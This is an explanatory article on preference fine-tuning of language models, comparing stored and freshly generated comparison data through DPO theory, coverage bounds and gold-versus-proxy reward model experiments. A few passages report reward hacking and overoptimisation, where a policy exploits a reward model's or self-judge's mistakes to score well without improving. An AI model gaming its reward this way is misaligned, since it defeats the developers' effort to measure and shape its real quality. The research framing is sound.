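# Old preference data or new: fine-tuning language models on stored comparisons and on freshly generated ones

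## How models are trained on comparisons, and what in a stored comparison can go out of date

Preference fine-tuning trains a language model on comparisons between responses, after the model has learned to predict text and follow instructions. Developers collect two responses to a prompt, and a person or an automated system marks the better one. A preference pair consists of the prompt, the *chosen* response, the *rejected* response, and the label showing which is which. The model being trained is called the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning, and it assigns a probability to every possible response to a given prompt. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), preference fine-tuning mainly affects style and preferences that are hard to quantify, with a smaller gain in ability.

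Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so developers now get many of their labels from reward models and AI judges instead. A reward model is a language model with an extra output layer that turns a prompt and a response into a single score. Developers train it on preference pairs collected earlier. An AI judge is a general chat model instructed to pick the better response or grade each one.

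### From a comparison to a loss

Most of these methods rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. Suppose every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden quality score $r(x,y)$. The probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of three gives 0.95. Only the difference counts, so adding ten to both scores changes nothing. Training a reward model means adjusting its scores until the labels in the dataset are as probable as possible under this formula.

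The older recipe then ran reinforcement learning against the reward model. The policy generated responses, the reward model scored them, and training raised the expected score minus a penalty for drift:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps the policy close to text on which the reward model is accurate and stops the output from collapsing into a few high-scoring answers.

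Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without the separate reward model. The objective above has an exact solution: the best policy is the reference model with each response reweighted by its reward,

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The trouble is $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible response, which is far too expensive to compute. But one can turn the equation round and write the reward in terms of the policy, $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The awkward term depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so it cancels. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO), here for one pair with chosen response $y_c$ and rejected response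 $y_r$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right).$$

Each fraction is a response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. The loss falls when the chosen response's fraction rises relative to the rejected one's. Training averages this loss over the dataset, and Lambert writes it in four lines of code in *Lecture 6* of his course on the subject.

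Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −42 and the rejected one −40, and $\beta$ is 0.1. At the start the policy is identical to the reference model, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0) \approx 0.693$. Some steps later the policy gives the two responses −40 and −45. The chosen response has gained 2 and the rejected one has lost 5, a difference of 7. Multiplying by $\beta$ gives 0.7, so the loss is now $-\log \sigma(0.7) \approx 0.403$. The size of each update also depends on how wrong the current ordering is, so the pair's weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.332. If the label were reversed and the probabilities stayed the same, the loss would be 1.103 and the weight 0.668, and every step would move the model in the opposite direction.

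Computing the DPO loss doesn't require knowing who wrote the responses or when someone labelled them. This makes DPO convenient for stored data, regardless of the loss's effect on responses the policy would rarely produce.

The choice of $\beta$ also affects how out of date stored comparisons become, because it controls how far the policy moves from the reference model, and a smaller value lets it move further. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, varied $\beta$ for a model built on Mistral 7B and measured the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with a baseline's. The rate was 7.6 percent before DPO, 14.0 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 16.3 at 0.01, then 12.4 at 0.005. A second model, built on Llama 2, degenerated at 0.005. The best results therefore came from letting the policy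 move much further than earlier projects had allowed, which also makes its responses differ more from those stored at the start.

### Three ways of supplying the pairs

In the recipe of Rafailov and colleagues, developers sample two fresh responses per prompt from the reference model, have people label them, and train on the result. But Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge that in practice people would rather reuse public datasets than generate and label new samples. If the model that generated a dataset's responses is not available, they advise first training a reference model to imitate the chosen responses, which reduces the mismatch between the two models.

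The best-known public dataset of this kind is *UltraFeedback*. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected 63,967 instructions from six existing datasets. For each instruction, they picked four models at random from a pool of 17, ranging from GPT-4 and Google's Bard to Alpaca-7B and Pythia-12B. The pool included large and small models from the same families so that no single writing style would correlate with quality. GPT-4 then received all four responses in one prompt and scored each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, using written descriptions of each score. This produced scores for 255,864 responses, and some of those scores later proved wrong.

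The usual way to turn scores into pairs, as Lambert describes it, is to take the highest-scoring response as chosen and a random lower-scoring one as rejected. Liu and colleagues trained two models on a version with about 64,000 such pairs, going through it three times. Neither model is in the pool of 17, so both learned entirely from other models' text. This is *offline* training in the strict sense used in *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), which means that nobody can query the judge once training begins.

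Iterative DPO reopens the line to the judge between rounds. Dong and colleagues started from their own instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B and a reward model that they had trained beforehand on open datasets. Each round went like this:

1. Take 20,000 prompts that earlier rounds have not used.
2. Sample 16 responses to each from the current policy, half of them at a higher randomness setting than the rest.
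3. Score all 16 with the reward model and keep the best and the worst as a pair, unless the two are the same.
4. Add the new pairs to those from earlier rounds and run DPO over the accumulated data for two passes, starting from the latest policy but with the original model still as the reference.

They ran three rounds. Among other versions of the loop, *PILAF* (2025) generates new responses to every prompt in each round, and *AIPO* (2024) replaces both the policy and the reference model each round.

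The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) classifies iterative DPO as on-policy, meaning that it trains on the current policy's own responses. This is true at the start of a round but becomes less true as training changes the policy. In Dong and colleagues' first round, with 20,000 pairs, batches of 128 and two passes, the policy takes about 310 steps on responses that its starting version wrote. By the third round, the accumulated data also contains pairs from two earlier policies.

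Fully online training shortens the interval to a single step. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes online AI feedback, in which the current model generates two responses at every training step, an AI judge picks the better one, and the model trains on that pair immediately with the DPO loss. Human labellers would be too expensive at this pace.

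Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, place offline and online training on one scale. They keep two copies of the model, one that trains and one that generates responses, and copy the weights from the trainer to the generator every $s$ steps. Fully online DPO has $s = 1$, and their semi-online runs use values of 5, 10 and 100. Offline DPO has $s = \infty$, meaning the generator gets its weights only once, before training. Their stored responses are therefore closer to what the policy would generate than UltraFeedback's are, because they come from the model that training starts with.

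### Two ways a stored pair can age

*Response staleness* occurs when the responses in a pair no longer resemble what the policy writes. It grows as training goes on. Dong and colleagues cite an earlier run at Anthropic in which responses became, on average, more than $e^{25}$ (about 72 billion) times as probable under the trained policy as under the starting model. The factor is so large because it compounds over a whole response. For an answer of 200 tokens (word fragments), it amounts to about 13 percent more probability per token. Still, a dataset sampled from the starting model would contain very few responses like the ones the later policy favours. If the responses come from other models, the mismatch can exist from the first training step.

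*Label staleness* occurs when a stored label differs from the one the current judge, reward model or written standard would give. This can happen when a developer switches to a stronger judge, retrains the reward model, rewrites the guidelines or even just changes the judge's prompt. Cui and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the UltraFeedback responses in two ways, once on the four aspects with all four responses side by side, and once with a single overall grade for each response on its own. They trained a reward model on each set of ratings, mixed with the same other data. On one test set of human choices, the model trained on aspect scores agreed with 65.2 percent of the choices and the one trained on overall grades with 62.0 percent. On three other test sets, the two models were within about a point of each other.

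The two kinds of staleness can occur separately. A correct solution to a maths problem beats an incorrect one under any competent judge, however unlike the current policy's writing both may be. Conversely, a pair that the policy generated this morning has a stale label by the afternoon if the developer replaced the reward model at noon and the new one ranks the two responses the other way. Crossing the age of the responses with the source of the labels gives four combinations:

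| Combination | Where the responses come from | Where the labels come from | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old responses, old labels | A stored dataset | The original judge | DPO on UltraFeedback, as Liu and colleagues ran it |
| Old responses, relabelled | A stored dataset | A current judge | A newer reward model rescoring UltraFeedback |
| New responses, frozen judge | The current policy | A judge fixed before training | Iterative DPO as Dong and colleagues ran it |
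| New responses, updated judge | The current policy | A judge that changes during training | Self-rewarding models |

Relabelling repairs only the label. If the policy would never write either response, a better opinion about which one wins does not alter that.

A frozen judge's labels on new responses are up to date only in the sense that it would give the same ones again today. The judge learned from older pairs of responses, written by older models, and as the policy changes, it has to score text less and less like those pairs. Its new labels can then be wrong in ways that an updated judge or a person would notice.

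Self-rewarding models are one attempt to keep updating the judge during training. A single model writes the responses and grades them, so each round of DPO changes the judge along with the policy, though not necessarily for the better. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* reports the objection that led to a successor method, meta-rewarding. The objection is that self-rewarding training neglects the model's judging, and that a judge that stops improving leaves the policy with little more to learn from it and encourages reward hacking, in which the policy scores well without getting better.

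Many published comparisons of stored and fresh data change both the responses and the judge. A common design compares DPO on UltraFeedback, which contains other models' responses scored by GPT-4 in 2023, with DPO on the policy's own responses scored by a newer reward model. If the second run performs better, the cause may be the newer responses, the newer labels, or both. The runs often select pairs differently too, and the best and worst of 16 samples will usually differ more in quality than the best of four and a random lower-scoring one.

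Dong and colleagues report a length-controlled win rate of 22.5 percent for ordinary offline DPO and 31.3 percent for their iterative version. That difference of about nine points measures the value of fresh responses only if the offline pairs were labeled by the same reward model and chosen by a similar rule. Lanchantin and colleagues have a cleaner design. In their instruction-following experiments, one frozen reward model ranks the responses at every setting of $s$, and the pair is always the highest-scoring and the lowest-scoring response, so a difference between their DPO runs at $s = \infty$ and $s = 1$ suggests an effect of the responses' age. Because the reward model never changes, those runs cannot show the effect of out-of-date labels.

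## What the mathematics says about old responses and old labels

The DPO loss does not include a pair's origin or age, but both could still affect the policy that training moves towards. Under ideal conditions, that policy depends only on the labels. Those conditions are strong, and when they fail, the policy also depends on where the responses came from.

### The policy that DPO aims at

The reward objective with its KL penalty has exactly one best policy, the reweighted reference model $\pi^*$ introduced above. To see why, write the reward in terms of $\pi^*$, as in the derivation of DPO, and put it into the objective. For one prompt, this gives

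$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

Only the last term contains $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only between identical distributions, so the maximum is at $\pi = \pi^*$.

DPO reaches the same policy through labels. Suppose that a pair $(y_1, y_2)$ makes up a share $\mu$ of the data and that the judge prefers $y_1$ a fraction $p$ of the time. The pair then contributes

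$$\mu\,\big[-p \log q - (1-p)\log(1-q)\big], \qquad q = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_2)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\right)$$

to the average loss. The bracket is smallest at $q = p$, whatever the value of $\mu$. The writers of the responses affect $\mu$, which is only the pair's weight in the total. A policy that achieves $q = p$ for every pair therefore minimises the loss under any weights, and solving for it gives

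$$\log \frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{1}{\beta} \log \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The right-hand side contains the reference model, $\beta$ and the labels, and nothing about where the responses came from.

For this to hold, the data must be unlimited, so that the observed fraction equals $p$. Every response must appear in comparisons that connect it to all the others. The judge must follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the network must be able to represent the resulting policy. Writing the reward in terms of log-ratios requires no further assumption, since Rafailov and colleagues prove that every reward consistent with Bradley–Terry has an equivalent in that form.

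One common way of building datasets gets round this result. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, work out the minimiser when the chosen responses come from one distribution, $\pi_w$, and the rejected ones independently from another, $\pi_l$. They find

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

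With $\beta = 1$ and rejected responses from the reference model, this is $\pi_w$, so the policy imitates whoever wrote the chosen responses. A developer builds such a dataset by always marking a stronger model's answer as chosen. The label then records which source a response came from, so replacing the writer of the chosen responses also replaces the labels.

### An old judge and a current one

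In a simple example, one prompt has two possible responses, A and B. The reference model writes each half the time, and $\beta = 1$. The formula above then reduces to $\pi(A) = p$, so the policy should write A exactly as often as the judge prefers it.

Suppose an old judge preferred A to B in 80 percent of comparisons and the current judge prefers A in 30 percent. The target probability of A is 0.8 with only old labels and 0.3 with only current ones. If half the labels come from each judge, the target equals the fraction of all labels favouring A, which is $0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.55$. The policy then writes A more often than B, although the current judge prefers B in 70 percent of comparisons. This happens whenever old labels make up more than 40 percent of the data.

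More labels in the same proportions don't fix this, because even a million would only give a more precise estimate of 0.55. Sampling A and B again from the current policy doesn't help either if the old judge labels them.

A smaller $\beta$ makes the disagreement worse, because it multiplies the log-odds by $1/\beta$:

| Labels in the data | Fraction preferring A | Target for A at β = 1 | Target for A at β = 0.1 |
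|---|---|---|---|
| Old judge only | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.999999 |
| Current judge only | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.0002 |
| Half from each | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.88 |

At $\beta = 0.1$, an ordinary setting, training on mixed labels that slightly favor A produces a policy that generates A 88 percent of the time.

With three or more responses, mixing labels from old and current judges can also make DPO's result depend on the source of the responses, even if each judge alone fits Bradley–Terry perfectly. Suppose the old judge prefers A to B and B to C at 80 percent each, which under Bradley–Terry means A beats C 94 percent of the time, while the current judge is indifferent among all three. The averaged labels are 65, 65 and 72 percent. No set of scores produces those numbers, since two steps of 65 percent imply 78 percent for A against C. DPO therefore fits a compromise that depends on how often each pair occurs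 in the data.

The training target also combines the labels with the reference model's existing behaviour. If the reference model writes A 80 percent of the time and the judge prefers A 80 percent of the time, the two odds of 4 to 1 multiply to 16 to 1, and the target becomes 94 percent. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this for DPO and a wide family of similar losses in *Explicit Preference Optimization*. They define the ideal policy as one that reflects human preferences in proportion, and suppose that the reference model matches it on some prompts and is far from it on others. Under mild assumptions about the labels, any policy that minimises the loss and improves on the poor prompts must get worse on the prompts where the reference model was already ideal.

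Replacing the reference model between rounds, as AIPO does, can make training count the same preference again each time. If a judge prefers A 80 percent of the time in every round, three fully solved rounds would raise the model's odds for A from 1:1 to 64:1, or 98.5 percent. For this reason, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, advise keeping the original reference model throughout. They want to match a whole distribution of preferences. A developer who only wants the highest-scoring answer might not mind the repeated counting.

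### A response that the data never show

Now add a third response, C, to the prompt, with a reference probability of one third for each. The stored pairs still compare only A and B, and the judge still prefers A 80 percent of the time. The loss contains $\pi(A)$ and $\pi(B)$ only through their ratio, which should be 4 to 1. These three policies therefore have exactly the same loss:

- A 80 percent, B 20 percent, C never
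- A 40 percent, B 10 percent, C 50 percent
- A 8 percent, B 2 percent, C 90 percent

If C is excellent, the first policy fails to take advantage of it, and if C is terrible, the third policy performs very badly. Collecting more comparisons between A and B cannot distinguish the policies.

How training affects C depends on the model. Pan and colleagues state a theorem that a gradient step on the DPO loss leaves the probability of an absent response unchanged. This is true of the step's direct effect, but probabilities must add up to one, so C's probability can still change. In the simplest model, with one adjustable score per response, training raises A's score and lowers B's by the same amount. C's probability then falls from 33 to 29 percent, while A ends at 57 percent and B at 14. A language model also shares its parameters across all responses, so training on A and B can raise or lower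 C's probability, and the loss doesn't reflect the change.

According to Pan and colleagues, training raises the probability of a response in the data if it wins more often than the current policy implies, and lowers it if it wins less often. A good response that an old judge undervalued will therefore become less likely. Training also does nothing to raise the probability of a good response that is missing from the data.

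As the stored responses grow stale, more and more of the model's output consists of cases like C. Training on the stored pairs keeps correcting the relative odds of texts the model has largely stopped writing, but affects the texts it does write only through spillover.

### Coverage and the value of fresh samples

A response can also appear in the data but too rarely to learn from. Coverage theory deals with this case, and its most developed result for DPO is by Kim and colleagues (ICML 2026).

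The analysis uses a simplified setting in which each response has a known list of $d$ features. A policy is the initial model with its responses reweighted by the exponential of a weighted sum of those features, and learning means finding the right weights. The target policy belongs to this class, and its weights lie within a distance $R$ of the origin. An oracle labels every pair according to the true Bradley–Terry preferences.

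Coverage, $C$, is the smallest number such that, in every direction of feature space, the variance among the target's responses is at most $C$ times the variance among the sampler's. The definition uses variance because a pair provides information only if its two responses differ.

For example, suppose there are only two possible responses. The target writes each half the time, while the sampler writes one of them only once in a thousand times. Two draws from the target differ half the time, but two draws from the sampler differ only about once in 500 pairs, so learning from this sampler takes about 250 times as many pairs. In Kim and colleagues' setting, $C$ can grow exponentially with $R$, though it may be far smaller.

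Their lower bound applies to every method, including DPO, that uses only $n$ labelled pairs sampled from the initial policy. In the worst case, the method's error cannot fall faster than about $\sqrt{C/n}$. The proof uses a case with a single prompt, a target that spreads its probability almost evenly over the responses, and an initial policy that rarely generates some of them. If the responses come from another language model, that model's coverage replaces $C$. Old responses are therefore not necessarily worse, since a dataset generated by stronger models might cover the target better than samples from a weak initial policy.

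In their on-policy DPO, a form of iterative DPO, the oracle labels the pairs and each round trains only on the newest batch, with the initial model as the reference. If the batch is large enough, each new policy is closer to the target than the last. A closer policy covers the target better, so the next batch is more informative even at the same size. The error shrinks by a constant factor each round until it reaches a floor that depends on the batch size and no longer on $C$.

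To get the error down to $\varepsilon$, the two approaches need roughly

$$n_{\text{offline}} \gtrsim \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad n_{\text{on-policy}} \approx \max\!\left(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\; C \ln\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

labelled pairs, leaving out constants and some logarithmic factors and assuming that the true rewards stay within a fixed range. With $C = 1{,}000$, $R = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is 100,000 pairs against about 3,900. Poor coverage multiplies the whole cost of precision for the offline learner, while the on-policy learner pays for it mainly at the start. It does have to pay, though: its batches also need about $C$ pairs before any learning happens.

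The middle rounds can use smaller batches under a slightly stronger assumption about how coverage improves. Fresh comparisons are then most useful early, when coverage is poor, and at the end, when the aim is precision.

Gains on real models are much smaller than these rates suggest, so a factor of 25 calculated from the formulas shouldn't be expected in practice. Kim and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct for chat with both approaches. Its length-controlled win rate was 41.3 percent after three passes of offline DPO and 45.4 percent after three on-policy rounds. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the lower bound describes a worst case and a strong instruction-tuned model probably starts with decent coverage.

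Kim and colleagues also show that part of the data can come from a fixed plan. Their hybrid sampler takes half of each batch from the current policy and half from a distribution that they compute before training. They choose this distribution by optimal experimental design, a statistical method for choosing measurements that minimize worst-case uncertainty, so that no direction in feature space stays poorly measured. The first round gives a policy with good coverage, and the second completes the training. Each batch needs about $dR^2/\varepsilon^2$ pairs, regardless of $C$.

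Responses fixed in advance can be very useful if somebody has chosen them to cover a wide range. But such a selection is hard to compute when fine-tuning a language model, because the method needs known features and a separate calculation over the possible responses to every prompt. The paper's main experiments do not test this method.

The theorem by Kim and colleagues assumes an exact oracle throughout, so it addresses the problem of old responses but not that of old labels. They acknowledge that with a flawed oracle, the policy converges to the oracle's preferences rather than the true ones. They make this limit explicit for reward distillation, a related method that trains the policy to match differences between reward scores. Reward distillation converges faster than on-policy DPO because it avoids the noise of yes-or-no labels, but its guaranteed error bound never falls below the reward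 model's own error.

### The puzzle of the reward model trained on the same pairs

An exact oracle supplies new information about the true preferences in every round. But in many comparisons of online and offline training, the "oracle" is a reward model fitted to the same stored pairs that offline DPO uses. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, point out that it is odd for online training to work with such a reward model. By the data processing inequality from information theory, processing data can lose information about its source but never add any. A reward model fitted to 10,000 human comparisons therefore cannot contain more information about human preferences than those comparisons do, and sampling new responses from the policy adds none.

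They prove this as a theorem. Every policy defines a reward, which is the sum of the log-probabilities it assigns to a response's tokens. If the reward model can express exactly the same rewards as the policy, then finding the reward that best fits the labels and computing its best policy gives the same result as fitting the policy directly. If the loss includes a reference model, the proof also requires the policy class to contain the unrestricted optimum. Both versions assume perfect optimisation.

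A later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, submitted to ICLR 2026, states that both routes have the same set of optima, whatever the coverage of the data. Coverage still matters, because it determines how many optima there are. In the example with A, B and C, a reward model fitted to the stored pairs learns the difference between A's score and B's but nothing about C's, so both routes allow the same infinite family of policies. The theorem also implies that fresh samples don't correct outdated labels in this setting. A reward model fitted to the old judge's comparisons will label A the winner 80 percent of the time on those samples too, so the target stays at 0.8.

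In practice the two routes give different results. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise forum posts, using the DPO loss for both. Offline DPO trained on the human-labelled pairs. Online DPO used no new human labels. It sampled 25 summaries per prompt, ranked them with a reward model trained on those same pairs from the same starting checkpoint, and trained on the best and the worst. GPT-4o then compared the results with summaries written by people. At 1.4 billion parameters, offline DPO won 49.7 percent of the comparisons after one pass and 52.2 percent after two. Online DPO won 56.1 percent when it started from the same checkpoint and ran for as many steps as the single offline pass, and 59.3 percent when it started from the offline model.

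Swamy and colleagues considered several explanations for the gain and found each incomplete. Better control of drift from the reference model cannot fully explain it, since both sides of the comparison used the same penalty. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed the result, which is evidence against the explanation that redundant samples simply make optimisation easier. The gain also didn't depend on the reward model having seen varied data, because it persisted when all the training pairs came from a single model. Tang and colleagues had concluded in 2024 that on-policy samples are valuable in themselves, but that doesn't explain how they help when their labels are only guesses based on the old data.

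#### Judging may be easier to learn than writing

Swamy and colleagues answer that recognising a good response is often simpler than producing one. In those cases, limited data is enough to fit a fairly simple reward model. The second stage returns a policy that is optimal for that model, so the whole procedure searches only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward model. Offline DPO searches among all policies and needs more data to find the right one.

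DPO cannot take the same shortcut, although its policy is also a reward model. An ordinary reward model scores only the finished text, but in DPO the probability of each token has to reflect the value of everything that could follow it. Fitting those probabilities means learning to generate text from the start.

The answer depends on three assumptions. First, the task must have a judge that is simpler than its best policy. Second, training must need fewer examples to find simple functions than complicated ones, even when the network could represent both equally well. Swamy and colleagues list several possible reasons, such as a bias of gradient descent towards simple solutions, but do not commit to one. Third, the second stage must find the best policy for the judge without loss. Given that, Swamy and colleagues prove that the two-stage method equals a direct fit restricted to the smaller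 set of policies.

They have some evidence that judging summaries is simpler than writing them, because a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy. They also predicted that online training would lose its advantage where judging is no simpler than writing, and tried two such tasks. For two-word summaries, online DPO improved on offline DPO by at most about one percentage point. When summaries were scored with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a hidden reference summary, there was no improvement.

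Both outcomes fit the hypothesis, but they also fit other explanations. There are far fewer two-word summaries than long ones, so stored pairs probably cover them much better, and coverage theory would also predict a smaller gap. With ROUGE-L, a reward model has no access to the hidden reference for a new prompt, so its labels on fresh summaries are bound to be poor. Any explanation that depends on accurate labels would predict the same failure.

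The hypothesis also implies that the gap should disappear with unlimited data, because enough pairs would determine the writer directly. In their experiments, the gap stayed at 10 to 12 points as they varied the amount of data. They reply that summarisation would need far more pairs than the dataset holds, which may be right but leaves the prediction untested.

#### An explicit reward model may have a smaller estimation error

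Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) found the same gap in experiments with a simulated judge. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, they also question a premise of the equivalence theorem, arguing that a policy expresses a richer set of preferences than a reward model of the same size.

Their theorem concerns a finite set $\mathcal{F}$ of candidate preference models, one of which is correct. With $n$ labelled pairs, the best-fitting candidate has, with probability at least $1-\delta$, an expected squared error of at most

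$$\frac{2\log(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}{n},$$

where Hellinger distance, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, defines the error. Take 10,000 pairs and $\delta = 0.05$. A million candidates give a bound of 0.0034, and a trillion give 0.0061. A richer set of candidates needs more data for the same guarantee.

They compared the output layers to show that the policy's set is richer. For a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, the reward model's final layer has about 2,000 parameters and produces one number per response. The policy's final layer has about 103 million and produces a probability for every possible token at every position. They also trained both models on randomly assigned labels. The DPO-trained policy memorised the labels almost perfectly, while the reward model did no better than guessing.

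The argument has several weaknesses, some of which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Real networks are not finite sets, so the formula shows at most how error scales with the effective size of the set. The comparison holds only for models of the same scale. A looser upper bound does not prove that the error is larger. The random-label runs lasted three passes at a single learning rate, so they show how readily each model fits noise under that schedule, not the limit of what it can represent.

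The argument has a bigger gap for iterative DPO. The theorem bounds the error only on responses from the same distribution as the stored pairs, so it does not cover a frozen judge scoring newer text.

If the gain comes from the reward model, it should help even without new responses. Zhang and colleagues build on this idea with a method that keeps the stored pairs but replaces each hard label with a blend of that label and the reward model's estimated probability. If the judge would prefer A in 80 percent of comparisons, a single stored label will favor B 20 percent of the time, while an accurate estimate will always be 0.8. They prove that true probabilities never make the training loss noisier than hard labels do, and usually make it less noisy. Training can therefore make better use of the same stored information, which is consistent with the data processing inequality. In their controlled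 experiments, the method closed about half of the gap to iterative DPO.

Using the reward model's estimates as labels adds a bias proportional to the model's average error, and collecting more pairs does not by itself shrink that bias. Whether the method helps therefore depends on how accurate the reward model is. The guarantee also assumes that the stored labels reflect the preference the policy should match. If they came from an old judge, a reward model fitted to them may estimate a preference probability of 0.8 where the current judge would give 0.3, and the smoother labels will lead the policy more reliably to the outdated target.

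## Controlled experiments with a simulated human judge

Theory offers several possible reasons why fresh responses help, but human labels are a poor way to choose between them. People have compared only the responses already in a dataset, whereas a policy generates new ones throughout training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this problem by replacing human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treating its scores as the truth. This *gold* model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and smaller reward models, called *proxies*, were trained on most of those labels. Policies were then trained against a proxy while the gold model scored their output. The gold score rose, peaked and fell, although the proxy's score kept rising. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimisation. Beyond the peak, the policy is exploiting the proxy's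 mistakes.

The same device makes it possible to compare stored and fresh pairs with one known target:

1. Train a large gold model on human comparisons.
2. Replace the human labels in the dataset with the gold model's labels.
3. For the offline run, train the policy directly on these relabelled pairs.
4. For the online run, train a smaller proxy on the same pairs and let it label new responses from the current policy.
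5. Score both policies with the gold model.

This design guarantees that the stored labels agree with the final judge, while the fresh labels come from an imperfect copy of that judge. If the offline run does worse than the online run, stale labels cannot be the reason, because the offline run has the better labels.

### Fresh and stored pairs under one gold model

The founding comparison is *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, by Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024). They used four datasets: OpenAI's comparisons of summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, Anthropic's harmlessness dialogues, and Chat Arena, in which users compare the answers of two chatbots. All the models came from Google's T5 family. The gold model had 11 billion parameters, and the policies and proxies had 770 million each.

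Before preference training, Tang and colleagues fine-tuned the starting policy on all the stored responses, both chosen and rejected. The stored pairs therefore resembled the policy's own writing when preference training began, and became stale only as training changed the policy. This makes the test easier for stored data than a test using other models' text would be.

Both runs used IPO, a relative of DPO with the loss

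$$(\ell_c - \ell_r - m)^2,$$

where $\ell_c$ and $\ell_r$ are the logarithms of the two fractions in the DPO loss, for the chosen and the rejected response, and the strength of regularisation fixes the margin $m$. The DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the two log-ratios widens, but the IPO loss rises again once the gap exceeds $m$. The online runs took 4,000 steps with one fixed set of hyperparameters. For the offline runs, Tang and colleagues tried three learning rates, three regularisation strengths and up to 20,000 steps, so the tuning favoured stored data.

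The researchers measured each policy by how often the gold model preferred its responses to those of a fixed baseline, and plotted this win rate against the KL divergence from the starting policy. On all four datasets, the win rate rose and then fell as the divergence grew, with both online and offline training, as Gao and colleagues had described. At the same KL divergence, online training generally had the higher win rate, and its peak was higher on every dataset. The difference in peaks was larger for summaries and helpfulness than for harmlessness and Chat Arena.

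Gao and colleagues had warned against using KL divergence to compare different optimisation methods. In their experiments, reinforcement learning moved the policy much further for the same improvement than best-of-$n$ sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of $n$ responses. A policy can also drift in ways that have nothing to do with reward. Tang and colleagues used the same loss for offline and online training, which weakens the objection but doesn't remove it. The difference in peak win rates is the safer result because it doesn't depend on KL divergence.

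### The same pairs in a different order

One explanation for the gap is coverage, meaning that an online run produces more varied responses than the stored dataset contains. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved all 128,000 pairs generated in an online run (4,000 batches of 32), along with the proxy's labels, and trained a new policy offline on them.

If the new policy starts from the same weights and receives the batches in the original order, it should repeat the online run exactly. It did, apart from small numerical differences between runs, and the final policies performed similarly. The match required great care, because losing one or two batches, or splitting the same text into different tokens, made the learning curves diverge sharply.

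Then they shuffled the pairs, so a response from step 3,900 could appear in the first batch, when the policy would almost never have written it, and a clumsy answer from step 10 could appear at the end. Performance fell to roughly the level of ordinary offline training on most datasets, even though the responses and labels were the same.

Coverage alone therefore cannot explain the gap in those cases, and neither can the labels, which shuffling leaves unchanged. With perfect optimisation, the order would not matter, because the average loss over the 128,000 pairs is the same in any order. Shuffling did change how closely each response matched the policy at the moment of training. This is the most direct evidence in the study that response staleness does harm by itself.

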